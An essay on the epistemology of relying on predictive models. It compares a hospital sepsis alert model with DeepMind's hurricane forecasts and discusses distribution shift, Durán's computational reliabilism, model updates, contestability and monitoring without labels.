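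Suppose a simple model raises an alert for every patient with an antibiotic order. In each of two hospitals, 100 out of 1,000 patients have such an order. In the first hospital, 40 of those 100 patients have sepsis. In the second, where surgeons prescribe antibiotics as a precaution, only 10 do. The model receives the same inputs and raises 100 alerts in each hospital, but 40% of the alerts are right in the first and 10% in the second. Someone could discover this difference only by following the patients, because the program's calculations are the same in both hospitals.

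The point applies to far more complicated models. Let *X* stand for a patient's measurements and *Y* for whether she develops sepsis. A change in how common different values of *X* are will show up in the model's inputs. But if the chance of *Y* for a given *X* changes while the values of *X* stay equally common, "no function of *X* alone can detect the shift", as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) states. Any confidence signal inside the model is a function of *X*, so it can't detect the shift.

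In practice, several things often change at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the original model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. Between three weeks before the first cases and three weeks after, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have been at risk. COVID-19 may also have produced the same measurements as sepsis. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and they couldn't tell from the number of alerts which explanation was right.

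### A predictor that the weather keeps testing

Forecasters find out within days where a hurricane went. Google DeepMind's hurricane model debuted publicly in the 2025 season, and forecasters have since compared it with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that models like this one find subtle patterns in historical records. DeepMind's model doesn't calculate the physics of the air.

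| Forecasts | Storm's path | Storm's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Melissa, October 2025 | DeepMind equal or slightly better | – |
| 2025 season | DeepMind better | DeepMind better at most ranges |
| 2026 season to 6 September | DeepMind better | – |

The comparison for Melissa comes from slides by NOAA, the agency that runs the Center. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) gives preliminary results for storm paths that season, and its *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) gives preliminary results for storm strength. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) covers the 2026 season. The official forecasts were hard to beat. According to CIRA's *New Publication*, the Center predicted the paths of Atlantic storms in 2025 more accurately at every range than it had on average in 2020–2024.

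The official forecasts aren't independent of the model, though. Meszaros (2026) explains in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the Center began using DeepMind's predictions in 2025. This may have improved the official forecasts and narrowed the gap. Forecasters also can't treat agreement between the model and the official forecasts as independent evidence.

Two seasons are also a short record. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) counts only 13 tropical storms in the Atlantic in 2025. If each storm is one trial, even a perfect record would be compatible, by the 3/*n* rule, with failure on about one storm in five. DeepMind's forecast of Hurricane Isaias in October 2026 was impressive, but it adds only one storm to the record. When Isaias formed, traditional models at first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana,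 while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

Sepsis alerts are much harder to score than storm forecasts. Meteorologists can agree on where a storm came ashore, and a forecast doesn't change the storm's course. But a sepsis alert can affect the evidence used to judge it. In their study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. They point out that an alert could prompt a doctor to order these, making it look more accurate than it was. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after hospitals adopted the new version, so the effect was probably small there.

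### Durán's computational reliabilism

In *Beyond transparency*, the philosopher Juan Durán (2025) argues that people can be justified in believing the output of an algorithm they can't see into, if the algorithm is reliable. By reliable, he means that it tends to give mostly true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, not just that it has a good past record. His view is a version of computational reliabilism and draws on Goldman's theory of justified belief. He contrasts it with the view that we must trace how the algorithm reached its output.

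Since nobody can observe a tendency directly, Durán proposes three kinds of indicator. The table applies them to the two models:

| Indicator | Examples | Original sepsis model | Hurricane model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Tests against real data, handling of errors, past success of similar methods | Good at Epic's three sites, worse in most outside tests | Best or close to it for two seasons |
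| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge, fit with established concepts and theories | Learned from billing records, a poor guide to who has sepsis | No explicit physics, but its engineers worked with hurricane scientists |
| Social assessment | Debate, replication, criticism | Little published until hospitals had used it for about three years | Outside experts publish scores during each season |

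Durán includes the last two because he thinks accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and reported an AUC of 0.95. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, it did no better than chance, so it had not simply memorised the faces. Durán answers that crime depends on laws and social conditions, and that nobody is justified in believing someone is a criminal because of the shape of his face.

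One could object that this appeals to something other than reliability. If the network were right about 95% of new faces, a reliabilist should apparently accept its outputs. Durán's case is stronger if we treat scientific knowledge as evidence about whether past accuracy will hold in new cases. He doubts the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs, and what we know about crime is a good reason to share that doubt.

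He also describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct because doctors gave these patients extra care. If a hospital had sent them home because of their low scores, they would have lost the care that made the scores accurate. A doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthma could have spotted this danger, which the test data could not have revealed.

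Durán's definition is unclear about how much the user must know. Suppose a nurse has never heard of any test of the sepsis model, but the copy in her hospital happens to be reliable. If reliability is enough, she is justified in believing its alerts, though her position is much like that of Norman the clairvoyant. If she must also know about the indicators, she does need reasons, but they concern the model's record and construction rather than its inner workings. The second reading is more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model. As in Brandom's account of knowledge, the nurse needn't hold all these reasons herself if a colleague who has checked the model does.

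Durán admits that he has no general way to weigh the indicators when they conflict. An administrator who chose the original sepsis model in 2018 had good figures from the developer, based on three sites, and no outside tests. The theory would have given her reason to be cautious, but no rule for deciding how much weight to give those figures.

### Reliable for which patients?

Hatherley objects to the advice that doctors should defer to a model whenever it is more reliable than they are, because a model can be reliable for one group and not for another. The model may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse in the local community or among patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons.

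The sepsis model's AUC depends heavily on which patients are included. Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.89 for all patients, but only 0.75 for those who entered hospital through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits in the study were by emergency patients whom the hospital never admitted, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Based on the study's figures, a model that only gave admitted patients a higher score than the rest would have an AUC of 0.82. Telling these two groups apart doesn't help a doctor on a ward, because all her patients have been admitted.

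The evidence for sepsis also changes from ward to ward. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that, within one hospital, 95% of the clinical measurements it examined were associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% in intensive care. In the same study, however, the machine learning models kept their accuracy across departments better than scores based on fixed rules did.

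Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. His concession answers the objection if we always say which patients a claim of reliability covers.

But every patient belongs to many groups. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care after an operation is an elderly, surgical and intensive care patient, and the model may have a different accuracy for each group. This is the generality problem again, and it has no general solution. A nurse deciding which patients on her ward to check first should want accuracy figures for patients on wards like hers. But very narrow groups contain too few cases to be useful. Tuttle and colleagues had data on almost 32,000 hospital stays,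 but only 54 cases of sepsis among patients under 34.

### When an update replaces the model

Hospitals can retrain a model when their mix of patients changes, but its track record then comes from a slightly different model. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same facts about two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may be the worse one, because an update that improves a model on average can make it worse in some cases. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't work out why the two versions disagree.

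Suppose the old version was correct for 900 of 1,000 patients, and the new one is correct for 930. If those 930 include 855 of the original 900, the new version has corrected 75 old mistakes and made 45 new ones. Hatherley describes a measure called the compatibility score, which here is 855/900, or 95%. The 45 new mistakes may be especially dangerous, because they are in cases where doctors had learned to trust the model. He cites research in which teams of people and AI systems did much worse after an update, and recovered only as the people learned when to trust the new version.

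Human experts change their minds too, and official guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley distinguishes these cases from model updates because a doctor can ask a colleague to explain a change of opinion, and because one update may affect millions of decisions at once. These are good reasons to take more care with updates, but they don't show that updated models are unreliable.

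A computational reliabilist can reply that the hospital should test each new version. Hatherley thinks this is essential but not enough, since testing the model alone doesn't show how well doctors will work with it. Testing two versions side by side can also be difficult. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts, so the old version ran in the background while the new one went live.

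Tuning the model locally creates more versions of it. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the model had to raise an alert at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A score of 30 would therefore have triggered an alert in Michigan but not at Emory, and a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what the scores meant.

The hurricane model changes too. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, mentions upgrades since the model's first season, so its 2025 results partly reflect an earlier version. He also stresses that rival AI models differ from it, so its success is no reason to trust them. But forecasters can start building a record for a new version with the next storm.

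### Are accurate predictions enough?

A person may have a complaint about a decision even if the model behind it is very reliable. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Alice Huang and Thomas Grote distinguish between justifying the use of a model for everyone and giving one person enough information to demand that a decision be reversed. Suppose a lender's model is right about 98% of applicants but has the wrong income on file for one of them. The model's accuracy is a reason for the lender to use it, but it doesn't help that applicant find the mistake. European data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, which is hard to do without knowing what the decision was based on.

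Critics of a right to explanation reply that it sets a double standard, because public bodies and even scientists often can't explain their decisions in such detail. They add that most people lack the statistical training to use the explanations. Huang and Grote therefore consider simpler explanations, such as "You would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher." They conclude that even these are poor at exposing errors in the data, and suggest letting people test the model on a limited number of their own cases.

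Durán's theory concerns when we may believe an output, so it is compatible with a separate duty to give reasons. That duty is weaker for a sepsis alert than for a loan decision. An alert prompts a nurse to look at a patient, and the doctor who then decides on treatment can explain that decision. An explanation of the alert might not help much, because even a faithful one describes the model and not the disease. The patients with the most to complain about may be those whose scores stay low as they fall ill. They get no alert, and nobody tells them there is anything to contest.

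### What the staff must believe on the model's behalf

A nurse who relies on an alert assumes that her patients resemble the ones used to test the model, that people would notice if the model began to fail, and that somebody has the job of checking. The model can't hold these beliefs, so the people who run the hospital must hold them and have grounds for them.

A hospital can support the belief that its patients are similar by testing the model on them before anyone acts on the scores, as Mass General Brigham did. Its staff can then choose their own threshold and find out how many false alarms to expect. Such a test covers only the period in which it took place. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in accuracy between March and August 2024, but that is little evidence of how accurate the model will be during the next epidemic or after a change of software.

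An abstention rule can exclude cases that a model has tended to predict poorly. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new version's scores during a patient's first hour unless blood count results are available, because early scores varied too much in Epic's tests. Depending on the health system, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues left these patients out when they measured accuracy. In Michigan, where the share was highest, the alerts caught 60% of the remaining cases but only 42% of all cases. The rule makes the scores staff see more trustworthy, but someone has to monitor the excluded patients in the meantime.

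Another way to withhold alerts is to mute them for some hours after each one, so that staff don't get constant repeats. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm earlier, and muting then hid the alerts that mattered.

Monitoring is meant to reveal errors after the model goes into use. Ideally, staff would compare alerts with outcomes, but this takes time and requires someone to decide who really had sepsis. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method for use when outcomes aren't available:

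1. Train the model so that it can also produce many slightly different versions of its predictions.
2. On familiar patients, record how far the most dissenting version disagrees with the main one, and repeat this many times.
3. On new patients, raise a warning if the disagreement is greater than in, say, 95% of those trials.

The method works like the weather station that blanks its display when its two sensors disagree. It did well in tests on several kinds of data, including hospital records, and often ignored harmless changes. With a 95% limit and a weekly check, a hospital should still expect two or three false warnings a year. The method's guarantees also depend on assumptions about the kind of shift. In the hospital where surgeons prescribe antibiotics as a precaution, all the versions could keep agreeing while most of their alerts were wrong. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled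 Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that nobody can estimate a loss of accuracy from inputs alone without further assumptions.

Staff provide another check on the model, but they notice excessive alerts more easily than missed cases. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses had reported getting too many. If the model had started missing more cases instead, there would have been fewer alerts, and the nurses might have had nothing to report.

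The belief that someone is checking the model is a belief about the hospital, not the model. A successful local test shows that somebody checked once, and a warning from a monitor is useless if nobody reads it or nobody has the authority to switch the model off. The National Hurricane Center publishes a report on its accuracy every year, and its records of individual forecast errors go back to 1970. Hospitals have no comparable public record for sepsis alerts. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.
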